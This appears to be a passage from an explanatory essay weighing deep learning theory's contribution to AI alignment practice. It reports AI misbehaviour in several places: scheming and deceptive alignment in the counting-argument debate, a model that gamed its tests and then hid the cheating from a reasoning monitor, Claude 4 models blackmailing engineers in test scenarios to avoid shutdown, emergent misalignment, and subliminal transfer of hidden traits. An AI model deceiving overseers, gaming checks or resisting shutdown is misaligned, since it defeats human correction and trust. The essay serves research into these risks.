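Simple functions can have far more volume in parameter space than complex ones. In a network with 20 on-off switches in place of weights, a function that depends on the positions of 5 switches leaves the other 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings compute it. A function that depends on 15 switches leaves only 5 free, so 2⁵ = 32 settings compute it. A randomly chosen setting would therefore be 1,024 times as likely to compute the first function as the second.

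### The counting argument

Hubinger applied these ideas to scheming in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* He assumed training so thorough that every surviving model fully understands what its developers want and behaves perfectly. He then compared three kinds of model to three figures who obey the Bible for different reasons. Christ shares God's values, Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible tells him, and Blaise Pascal fears punishment. In this analogy, there is only one way to be like Christ and there are a few ways to be like Luther. Schemers are like Pascal, who could have any long-term goal and still obey, so there are many more possible schemers than models of the other two kinds.

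He also put the argument in terms of description length. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge of the world and the same planning ability, so they differ mainly in how many bits it takes to specify their goals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the intended goal takes 500 bits and a schemer's goal of "paperclips forever" takes 50. If each extra bit halves a solution's probability, the schemer is 2⁴⁵⁰ times as probable, and the gap widens as the intended goal becomes more complicated.

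A bias towards less computation favors honest models, because a schemer has to work out each time it acts that playing along serves its real goal. Hubinger doubted that this would be enough. He cited double descent again, where the smallest network able to fit its data generalizes worst, and concluded that a strong bias of this kind would make models uncompetitive. The inference is weak because the curve he showed varied the width of a network, and widening a network doesn't give it more sequential steps to reason in.

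Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, set out the counting argument in steps:

1. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do well in training. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it must value the coins, something closely correlated with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, provided that scheming is a good way to pursue it.
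3. So more schemers than non-schemers do well in training.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The last step assumes that training doesn't strongly favor non-schemers, which Carlsmith was not willing to assume. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still eat Mexican food because he likes it better. Even a lopsided count might be easy to overcome. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, and each step of gradient descent could rule out half of the remaining candidates, 100 extra steps would be enough to offset the imbalance. But something in training has to favor honest models. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning a schemer has to do, a disadvantage he thinks outweighs any advantage from having a simpler goal. Honest models and schemers both need concepts such as honesty and human values to do their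 work, so a schemer is simpler only in that its motivation doesn't have to point at them.

He therefore relied on what he called the "hazy" counting argument, which is that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training will avoid it. He put the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model somewhat more capable than a human, trained by standard methods and aware of its situation.

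### The overfitting objection

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They took a real experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of possible functions is

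19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 10^430,100,828.

About 10^430,096,561 functions match the 992 training answers, and the fraction of them that gets even half of the other sums right is too small for standard software to calculate. A counting argument would therefore predict that the network fails to generalize, but it did generalize.

Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained "poisoned" image classifiers by adding a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out images. These networks fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images. Their weights were often close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds.

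Belrose and Pope argued that the counting argument for scheming fails because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when there is no reason to favor one. The principle gives different results depending on how the possibilities are divided up. They also argued that an AI's "goal" is only a summary of its behavior, so it makes little sense to imagine training selecting one at random. They put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

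Hubinger answered that he had never meant to count functions. A straight line is one function, but a huge number of programs compute it, many with parts that do nothing. Counting programs or weight settings therefore favors the line over memorization, just as the switches favored the simpler function. Critics pointed out that his talk had counted only one Christ, although any network has many equivalent settings of its weights. He said he had been explaining the idea at a high level. One critic suggested using the priors theorists can already calculate for very wide networks, including the neural tangent kernel. But the trainees who had tried this in 2022 saw no way to express deception in the kernel's terms.

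Carlsmith replied instead that generalization shows that training favors some kinds of solution, but someone still has to show that this preference counts against schemers. By analogy, if Bob prefers golf to the cinema even though his town has many more cinemas than golf courses, we learn little about where he eats. A schemer has learned the real patterns in its data and pursues the same goal in training and afterwards, so it isn't obviously like a network that memorizes. Belrose and Pope did offer some positive evidence against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes, while a schemer must change its behavior sharply on a subtle cue that it can get away with something. They presented this evidence only briefly, and it would need testing on large language models.

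In a later exchange under the essay, one commenter noted that the CoinRun remedy had worked even though countless strange goals would also have fit the altered levels. Steven Byrnes replied that a capable schemer is different, because any long-term goal gives it a reason to do well on every training task. The success of ordinary generalization is therefore weaker evidence about scheming than about most other failures.

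Belrose and Pope seem right that a raw count of functions or goals shows nothing. Their objection does not apply to a count weighted by volume, but such a count requires the relative volumes of schemers and honest models, which neither side supplied. In May 2026, *Counting arguments in AI safety* still set out the general form of the argument and linked to the 2024 essay.

### Measuring the volume

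Scherlis and Belrose (2025) later worked on measuring such volumes in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from a network's trained weights, move in a random direction, and record the distance r at which its predictions have changed by a set amount. With n parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. This average is extremely hard to estimate because a few rare directions dominate it and most samples miss them. In a network with 3.4 million parameters, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10^14,700 times as much. Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by sampling flat directions more often, but they still don't know how close it is to the true volume.

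They estimate that random initialization would produce something equivalent to Pythia 31M, a very small language model, with a probability of about one in 10^360,000,000. Their comparison between networks is more informative, because a poisoned image classifier ended training with a smaller volume than a normal one, as the volume account predicts. The difference appeared even on data where the two networks behaved alike, which is encouraging for efforts to detect hidden behavior.

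Scherlis and Belrose call their results broadly consistent with the volume account. They think its strongest version, in which training selects networks exactly in proportion to their prior probability and fit, is probably false for real networks. They prefer a weaker version that applies only to the choice between separate low-loss regions. They hope volume estimates could eventually help detect scheming, but they did not measure a scheming model. Poisoned networks are an imperfect stand-in for one because they had to learn arbitrary mistakes, whereas a schemer could use its general planning ability to decide when to misbehave.

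### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and coauthors accidentally found a case where researchers could observe whether training produced a narrow solution or a broad one. They fine-tuned safety-trained language models on examples of code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to some unrelated prompts, including innocuous ones such as a user saying they were bored. The narrow rule "write insecure code" fitted the new data, but the models had learned something closer to "behave badly". This effect is now called emergent misalignment, and later experiments got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reinforcement learning in which models gamed their rewards.

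In a 2026 follow-up, Anna Soligo and coauthors asked why models don't just learn the narrow rule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the follow-up's measures of efficiency and stability showed the general solution was much easier to reach. The idea resembles the circuit efficiency account of grokking, in which training shifts towards whichever mechanism fits the data more efficiently. The finding also provides evidence that the counting argument lacked about which solution training tends to produce when two fit the same data.

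To look for a way around this preference, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They hoped some runs would fit the data equally well but show less misalignment beyond financial advice. None did so to a meaningful degree, though the runs may all have ended up in the same region of weight space. They also trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some, so part of the effect may come from models losing their earlier safety training rather than learning a general "behave badly" solution.

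Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that there is one general solution. They measured how far each of 822 chatbot prompts lay from the fine-tuning prompts in the original model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the worse the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. That figure probably makes the method look better than it is, because they grouped the prompts before averaging their scores and reported the best-performing layer of each model. But the original models showed almost no such pattern, with a correlation of −0.07.

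Some of their other results are harder to reconcile with a single solution. Changing only the format of the training data, such as by rewriting medical advice as code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. Earlier work had found that models trained on different harmful data shared an internal "misalignment direction". Li and colleagues found that the directions matched closely for models trained on medical and financial advice (cosine similarity 0.77), but hardly at all for models trained on medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

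The size of the effect is also in doubt. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in response length explained most of the recovery. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push models back and forth between good and bad behavior. In November 2026, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still described the reason for such broad generalization as contested.

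None of these models was scheming, since they misbehaved openly. But the experiments are evidence against Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want", because a developer who fine-tunes a model on insecure code would not expect it to become hostile in conversation. The experiments don't support the counting argument either, since they show which solution training reached, not how many solutions of each kind there were.

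### Changes of mind

Theory did affect what some people believed. One reader of Hubinger's 2019 post wrote that understanding double descent had noticeably changed when they expected advanced AI to arrive. A reviewer gave Belrose and Pope's essay a grudging +9 in a retrospective review, then lowered the score to +1 after reading Byrnes's reply. Hubinger based much of his case for expecting deception on findings about inductive bias, including double descent, grokking and the work of Mingard's team.

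The main participants changed their views less. Carlsmith said it would be an important update for him if all the arguments for scheming turned out to be bogus, but he then defended the hazy version of the counting argument. His 25% probability of scheming assumes a capable, goal-directed model that understands its situation, so it is not quite comparable to Belrose and Pope's 0.1%. Even so, such a large gap between people discussing the same results suggests that the theory did little to constrain anyone's conclusions.

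Experiments on language models have narrowed the questions more than theory has. Researchers found emergent misalignment by accident, and theories of inductive bias had not led them to expect it. Within two years, other groups had varied the data, format and training schedule and overturned some of the early explanations. Carlsmith considers experiments the most promising source of evidence about scheming. But they are easier to run on emergent misalignment than on scheming, because researchers can see from a model's answers which solution it learned, whereas a competent schemer's answers would not reveal this.

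## Where the safety methods in use came from

Another way to judge theory's contribution is to trace the origins of the safety methods that AI companies use. Six are prominent in 2026: training from human feedback, training on written principles, tests for dangerous capabilities, monitoring of written reasoning, activation probes and sparse autoencoders. Mathematical theory about how networks train and generalize does not seem to have supplied the decisive step in any of them, though theory in a looser sense arguably did in one.

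### Human feedback

RLHF in its modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017). A person watches two clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A network learns a reward r that predicts these choices:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Here r(A) is the total reward for clip A. If A's reward is 1 higher than the other clip's, the formula gives a 73% chance that the person picks A. This is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, and chess ratings work in much the same way. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from roughly an hour of human feedback, a task for which there was no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

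The basic algorithm wasn't new either. Christiano and colleagues write that they follow the same approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014, and describe their key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning. The earlier work had assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features. Replacing that sum with a deep network required several changes, which the team adopted because early experiments showed that they helped. The team also tried a more principled way to choose which clips to ask people about. They trained several reward models and picked the clips on which the models' predictions differed most, since those answers should be the most informative, but in some tasks this made the results worse.

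### Principles, tests and written reasoning

Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles, in December 2022. A model criticizes and rewrites its own answers using a principle, and developers train it on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace many of the human choices used to train the reward model. The method works only if models judge answers well enough, and Anthropic found out whether they did by trying it.

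Tests for dangerous capabilities draw more on computer security than on machine learning. Testers work out what an attacker or a runaway system would need to do, then give the model those tasks, much as a company hires people to break into its own network. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the group that later became METR checked whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Scaling laws affected when Anthropic promised to run such tests, but not what the tests contained.

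Monitoring of written reasoning began as a by-product of efforts to improve models' scores. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Google found that language models solve more problems when they write out intermediate steps. Safety teams later realized that the text could also reveal what a model was doing. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used one model to read another's reasoning and detect when it gamed its tests. When they penalized the suspicious reasoning, the model kept cheating but no longer wrote about it. By then, theorists had proved, under standard assumptions, that written steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve problems it otherwise could not. This result came after the practice, but it is a useful argument for expecting hard tasks to leave a written trace.

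### Probes

An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. If a is the list of numbers in some layer, the probe calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · a + b))

and developers choose w and b so that p is high for one kind of example, such as deceptive answers, and low for another. The formula is ordinary logistic regression. According to Barez and colleagues, a series of papers from 2015 to 2018 popularized probes as a way to find out whether a layer's activations contained a sentence's length, its grammatical categories or the roles of its words. Safety researchers later applied the same tool to deception and misuse. A probe is cheap enough to run while a model is working, but it shows only that the information is present, and the model may not be using it.

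### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Of the safety methods in use, sparse autoencoders most plausibly came from theory. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes networks hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons, representing each feature as a direction and letting the directions overlap. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic studied when superposition occurs by building the toy models that Chan praises.

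A very small network can store two features, x₁ and x₂, in one neuron. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂, then estimates x₁ as max(h, 0) and x₂ as max(−h, 0). Both estimates are right unless both features are 1, in which case h is 0 and both are wrong. The average squared error is 2p². A network that uses the neuron only for x₁ and always outputs p for x₂ has an average error of p(1 − p). Sharing the neuron gives a lower error whenever p is below a third. At p = 0.05, the error is 0.005 with sharing and 0.0475 without it.

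Theorems from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, apply to much larger cases. If only k of n numbers are nonzero, someone who knows how the measurements were made can recover all n from roughly k log(n/k) suitable measurements. For a million features with 100 active at once, k log(n/k) is about 900. Multiplying by a modest constant suggests that a few thousand neurons might be enough.

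A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the compression. It converts a layer's activations a into a much longer list f of mostly zeros, then rebuilds a from f. Training lowers

‖a − Wf‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the reconstructed activations. The second term penalizes active features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Each column of W is a candidate feature, which researchers interpret by looking at the texts that activate it. By mid-2024 they could do this for models with billions of parameters.

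The theorems never guaranteed that the method would work. They assume that the network stores its knowledge as sparse features and that the directions are known, but an autoencoder has to learn the directions. The failure modes Barez and colleagues list include features that never activate, duplicates, features that split or absorb one another, and sets of features that change with the random seed. The last is probably the most troubling, because if two runs on the same model find different features, it is hard to argue that either has found the model's own units.

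In March 2025, Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that plain probes detected unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests better than probes built on sparse autoencoder features. By December, the team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, and that it would measure its progress by experiment. Its motivating example came from Anthropic, where Jack Lindsey's team had tried to make Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware that it was being tested. Nanda (2025) wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the model's activations, worked better there than more complex methods.

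Anthropic's own team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but now favors research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes tools that read activations more urgent. Besides sparse autoencoders, these tools include natural language autoencoders, for which Anthropic trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text.

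Even the problem that sparse autoencoders address may be smaller than it looked. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses findings by the interpretability company Goodfire that single neurons are more readable than researchers had assumed. When Goodfire pruned 92% of neuron activations in one type of model, starting with the weakest, the loss rose by only 2.9%. Goodfire also found that most neurons fire in one kind of context for one kind of reason. Outsiders cannot tell whether the same is true of companies' private architectures.

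### Six origins

| Method | Source of the decisive step | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Experiment | The formula and basic algorithm already existed; the 2017 team made them work with deep networks |
| Written principles | Experiment | Anthropic found by trial that a model's judgments could replace many human ones |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Another field (security) | Testers start from what an attacker would need to do and can ignore how the model learned |
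| Monitoring of written reasoning | Experiment | Researchers had models write out steps to raise scores, then found that the text exposed cheating |
| Activation probes | Interpretability | Researchers used simple classifiers to find out what a layer's activations contain |
| Sparse autoencoders | Interpretability | Theory gave a reason to look for sparse features, but researchers had to train autoencoders to see what they would find |

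### Subliminal learning

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have written, including for safety. In 2025 Alex Cloud and coauthors discovered a risk in this practice, which they called subliminal learning. They had a language model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers, and removed anything that wasn't a number. A second model trained on the lists came to prefer owls too. The effect generally didn't occur when the two models had started from different weights, and the paper includes a theorem that helps explain why.

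Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, restate the core of the proof in two equations. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and training then moves the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of rates at which the outputs to be imitated change with each weight. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ. One gradient step towards matching them moves the student by

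δ = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is the learning rate. Multiplying this by the teacher's own movement gives

δ · Δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the imitated outputs. The argument doesn't depend on what the data means.

Suppose a teacher's training changes a network's two weights by 3 and −1, and the output on some irrelevant input rises by 1 for each unit increase in either weight. The teacher's output on that input then rises by 2. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one gradient step toward the teacher's output, with η = 0.1, raises both weights by 0.2. The second weight moves the wrong way, but the dot product of the student's and teacher's weight changes is still positive, at 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.4. If the teacher's training was one small gradient step on some task, the student's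 step can't raise the loss on that task, to first order. The proof doesn't apply when the starting weights differ, because the gap between the outputs then also reflects that difference.

The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't give the size of the effect. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied a whole training run with a small digit classifier. The student's updates stayed weakly aligned with the hidden trait throughout, and this alignment helped the student acquire it. A proposed remedy weakened the alignment but did not prevent the transfer.

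Zhang and Chen found that transfer first rises and then falls as the teacher moves further from the shared starting point and the linear approximation gets worse. They also trained teachers to confuse two kinds of clothing, then trained students to imitate only the teachers' answers about handwritten digits. In a narrow standard network, the student picked up about 41% as much confusion as its teacher had, while in a convolutional network it picked up almost none. Both results are compatible with the theorem, since its guarantee allows for an effect of zero.

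*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the argument using a neural tangent kernel that links the imitated outputs to the hidden task. This version also explains why transfer improves when the student imitates more outputs and why random noise works better than real images as input. Experimenters already knew about both effects, so this is mostly retrodiction in Chan's sense.

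Results in language models have been less consistent. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied students trained by LoRA, an efficient method that restricts each change in the weights to a small number of directions, called its rank. One model named a wolf as its favorite animal 1% of the time when trained at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, and the effect disappeared when all the weights could change. It also largely disappeared when the system prompt in the test differed from the one used in training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer in three models trained without LoRA.

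Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without LoRA in a small model trained by plain gradient descent with a suitable learning rate. They also found it between models with different starting weights. To avoid mistaking noise for transfer, they counted only students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control. Among these students, the animal's probability rose by a median of 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student were the same Pythia model, but by only 0.8 points when the starting weights and data order both differed. In another family of models, the median rise was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when the starting weights and training corpus both differed.

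A shared starting point therefore makes transfer much stronger but is not necessary for it. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reached the stricter conclusion, that it is necessary, by another route, treating the teacher as essentially a random network whose quirks only an identical student can decode. Tang and colleagues' results are a problem for that account too. Tang and colleagues also built lists of random numbers that matched only how often the teacher used each number. In Pythia these lists kept 40–92% of the transfer, so much of the signal there was in the number frequencies.

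The theorem offered a reason why filtering by meaning might fail and gave later researchers a quantity to measure. But the practical warning came from the experiment and would be just as strong without the proof. Anyone who relied on the theorem to assume that training data from a model with different starting weights was safe would have been somewhat too confident.

### Teaching reasons

A recent improvement in safety training also came from experiment. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar scenarios, which lowered its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about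 1% with nearly three times as much data.

A much smaller dataset, 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, produced the same improvement. In it, a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. Most of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution. Without that step, the rate was 19%. Training on the advice data also gave better results on a separate, broader audit, whereas training on the test scenarios had mainly improved the test score.

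Claude 4's safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat. Kutasov and colleagues think that when the model had to act as an agent, it therefore fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, perhaps from science fiction. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had another name, which supports this explanation. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The explanation is plausible, but it is not mathematical, and the team reached it by comparing datasets. They describe several of their results as surprising.

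*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding, that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on documents about different sets of principles. Experiments like these are getting easier to automate. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and trained models by itself, and found fixes for all ten kinds of failure it worked on, as measured by public benchmarks.

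Yet Lindsey wrote in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Developers can evidently find training data that generalizes well, but they do so by trying many datasets, without a theory of inductive bias to guide the choice.

### Who gets the credit

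Giving each method a single origin is convenient but somewhat unfair, because the credit depends on where the history starts. A history of RLHF that begins in 2017 gives OpenAI and DeepMind nearly all the credit, yet Christiano and colleagues' own paper that year cited more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings or preferences. The paper also remarks that its method could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a theoretical framework from 2016. Its algorithm did not come from that framework, although a theorist could use the remark to claim that theory led to RLHF.

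Sparse autoencoders also have two histories. One starts with Anthropic's toy models, while Barez and colleagues trace them to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, citing papers back to 1996. Accounts of failure have the same bias as accounts of success, since the people who changed course usually write them. The DeepMind team wrote in its announcement that its pragmatic approach "has already shown itself to be more promising", which may well be true, but the team is judging its own decision.

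The tally also depends on whether interpretability counts as theory or experiment. The numbers below show how many of the six methods would be credited to each source.

| Rule for assigning credit | Deep learning theory | Experiment | Interpretability | Another field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive step each, as above | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Toy models of superposition count as theory | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
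| All interpretability counts as theory | 2 | 3 | – | 1 |
| All interpretability counts as experiment | 0 | 5 | – | 1 |
| The oldest ancestor gets the credit | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Under the last rule, statistics gets credit for human feedback and probes, sparse coding for sparse autoencoders, and security for capability tests. The second rule is probably the fairest to theory, because the toy models gave people a reason to build sparse autoencoders. Theory gets credit for two methods only if probes count, and fitting a logistic regression doesn't require a theory of learning.

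All five counts leave out ideas that have become too familiar to cite. In the 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues set aside part of the human comparisons to check for overfitting and penalized large weights to limit it. Both are standard statistical practice, and the paper cites no source for either. For the robot tasks they used trust region policy optimization, an algorithm whose inventors started with a procedure proven to improve the agent at each update and then approximated it. That proof is theory, but it concerns reinforcement learning in general and has little to do with neural networks. Counting background of this kind would give theory a share in most of the six methods, but the same standard would also give calculus a share.

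## Why theory seldom changes alignment practice

Researchers have offered many mostly plausible-sounding explanations for why deep learning theory so rarely reaches alignment practice, but a good explanation must also account for the cases where theory has changed practice. Companies use scaling laws to decide how to allocate computing power and, by Simon's account, have relied heavily on μP, the rule for reusing training settings from small models on large ones.

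### Simplified networks

Perhaps the most common explanation is that theorists study networks too unlike the ones companies train. The neural tangent kernel is the clearest example, because its theory is exact only for networks that do not learn features. Simon and colleagues partly agree with this explanation. They write that much of classical deep learning theory relied on highly simplified models of data, and they leave open whether solvable models can be applied to reinforcement learning, which developers use in later training.

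Even a mild idealization can change a theoretical result. Theorists often analyze the loss averaged over unlimited data, hoping that its good properties carry over to the loss on a finite training set. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (2026) proves that they can fail to carry over when the loss has sharp corners. In the problem it studies, the unlimited-data loss has a sphere of saddle points, which an optimizer can escape because the loss falls in some direction. With n training examples, false minima appear in a thin shell around that sphere, roughly 1/√n wide.

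μP is the awkward case for this explanation, because it came from an even stronger idealization, infinite width. Real models are far narrower than the limit requires, and Simon and colleagues admit that the theory does not fully account for how well the rule works. It seems to work because the best learning rate settles down quickly as networks widen. Their reply to skeptics is that a "local theory" of one part of the system can be useful long before anyone has a theory of a whole language model. An unrealistic assumption therefore does harm only if it distorts the quantity that someone wants to know. Infinite width barely affects the best learning rate under μP, but the kernel theory's version of it removes feature learning, and safety training depends on learned features.

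### Average losses and rare failures

Another gap, Chan complains, is that the new theory covers only aggregate quantities. Suppose a model behaves badly on one token in a billion, and its loss on those tokens is higher by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00000001, which nobody would notice. Simon and colleagues do not dispute this. They answer that researchers will probably need to study networks at several levels, using interpretability to connect the mathematics of training to a model's goals and personality.

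Mathematics can describe rare events, however. Jones and colleagues used it to forecast harmful answers, though their method came from statistics rather than deep learning theory. Averages have also been useful for safety, and Anthropic once used loss to decide when to test its models. A developer can use an average to judge whether a model has improved enough to need testing, but not to predict whether it will pass.

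### Late explanations and missing data

Chan also objects that theorists mostly explain what experimenters already know. Theories of neural collapse and of why scaling laws hold are examples. Simon and colleagues point out that a theory that comes after the experiments can still be useful. Aerodynamics developed partly in response to early aircraft, but then helped engineers build better ones.

The timing of a theory seems to matter less than Chan suggests. Varma's team predicted "ungrokking" before anyone had seen it, but there is no record of a developer using the result. Companies used scaling laws without an accepted explanation of them. A successful prediction is good evidence that a theory is true, but it helps a developer only if one of their decisions depends on it.

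Another view, which a commenter put to Chan, is that what is missing is a theory of data. There is good evidence that data matter. Induction heads form only if repeated text is common and predictable enough, and very different networks often learn similar things from similar data. Natural data also have regularities that a theory could use, such as Zipf's law, under which a language's second most common word appears about half as often as its most common. Simon and colleagues think the field needs both a theory of data and a theory of how networks learn from them.

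Grokking suggests that a theory of data would not be enough. In modular addition, the whole dataset is one table of sums, so researchers know it completely. They still can't calculate from the table when a network will generalize, because that also depends on the learning rate, weight decay and starting weights. But a theory of data would probably help with alignment more than with choosing a learning rate, because developers shape a model's character largely by choosing its training data.

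### Cheap experiments

Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to run experiments often, because deep learning experiments take few resources and produce results quickly. This also helps explain why practitioners can do without theory. A reader commenting on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* cites as a precedent the Wright brothers, who started with the published aerodynamic data, found that much of it was wrong, and built their own database.

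Anthropic's automated search for alignment fixes shows how cheap experiments have become. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 working in parallel on each failure, such as deception or flattery. For each attempt, a copy wrote a training method and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on benchmarks. Running a copy cost about $4 an hour, while the team paid human researchers $150 an hour for ideas. On all seven failures for which people submitted ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours.

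The comparison somewhat favored the automated method, because the people could not revise their ideas and the winning method was the best of roughly 150. But nobody in this process needed to know why a fix worked. Starting the search from a human researcher's idea didn't improve the results, so a theorist's suggestion might not have helped much.

This explanation also fits the exceptions. A company may train its largest model only once, so it cannot try twenty learning rates at full size. Scaling laws and μP let it learn from small runs instead. The explanation fits less well where an experiment would be dangerous. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose outcomes can safely provide feedback. A developer can't give a possibly treacherous system real power to see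 what it does. In such cases developers have no easy experiment to use in place of theory, which also makes the theory hard to check.

### Access, urgency and a young field

Some explanations concern institutions rather than the theory itself. *Resolution* argues that outside researchers may need to invest heavily in security before a company will share its strongest models, and that some companies may not be free to decide who gets access. Outside researchers have done most of their work on public models, such as Pythia and Gemma.

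Lack of access to models can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic's own researchers discovered induction heads, but that work did not lead to any documented training or release decision. Ji's team had full access to Pythia-1B and still found problems with singular learning theory's measurements on it. Those measurements would probably have been harder on a larger private model.

Resolution also thinks that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few bets, most of them purely empirical, because urgent work crowds out the rest, and it worries that the same could happen in its own organization. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic support this view, since both have moved towards research with nearer-term benefits. But both tried more ambitious research first, and DeepMind's team changed course partly because simpler tools did better in comparisons. The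 companies' narrow focus may therefore be a result of theory's weak record as well as a cause of it. Resolution was also recruiting and raising money when it made this argument.

Simon and colleagues put more weight on the field's youth, and no large organization was devoted to the theory of alignment when Resolution launched. But they trace deep learning theory back to the mid-twentieth century, so people have had a long time to work on some of its questions. They also think conferences reward technical difficulty and undervalue simple insights. If so, a larger field might mostly produce more theorems that nobody outside it can use.

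### Objections to the premise

Theory may influence practice more than citations indicate, because people stop citing successful ideas once they become common sense. A commenter discussing Hendrycks and Woodside's essay argued that theory underlies many choices of architecture and algorithm, and that some failures of image classifiers appeared in theoretical work before anyone saw them in real systems.

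This probably explains some missing citations, but it is hard to test because that would require showing that an idea began as theory and that engineers adopted it afterwards. The deep learning results that are clearly used, such as scaling laws and μP, have also kept their names.

Others accept that theory has little influence but deny that safety is unusual in this respect. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that AI researchers have largely given up trying to understand minds and now build more powerful systems by training enormous networks on enormous amounts of data. Simon and colleagues agree that theory plays little part in everyday deep learning practice. However, it does seem to have had slightly more influence outside safety. Besides μP, Simon and colleagues list theoretically motivated optimizers, which make training more efficient.

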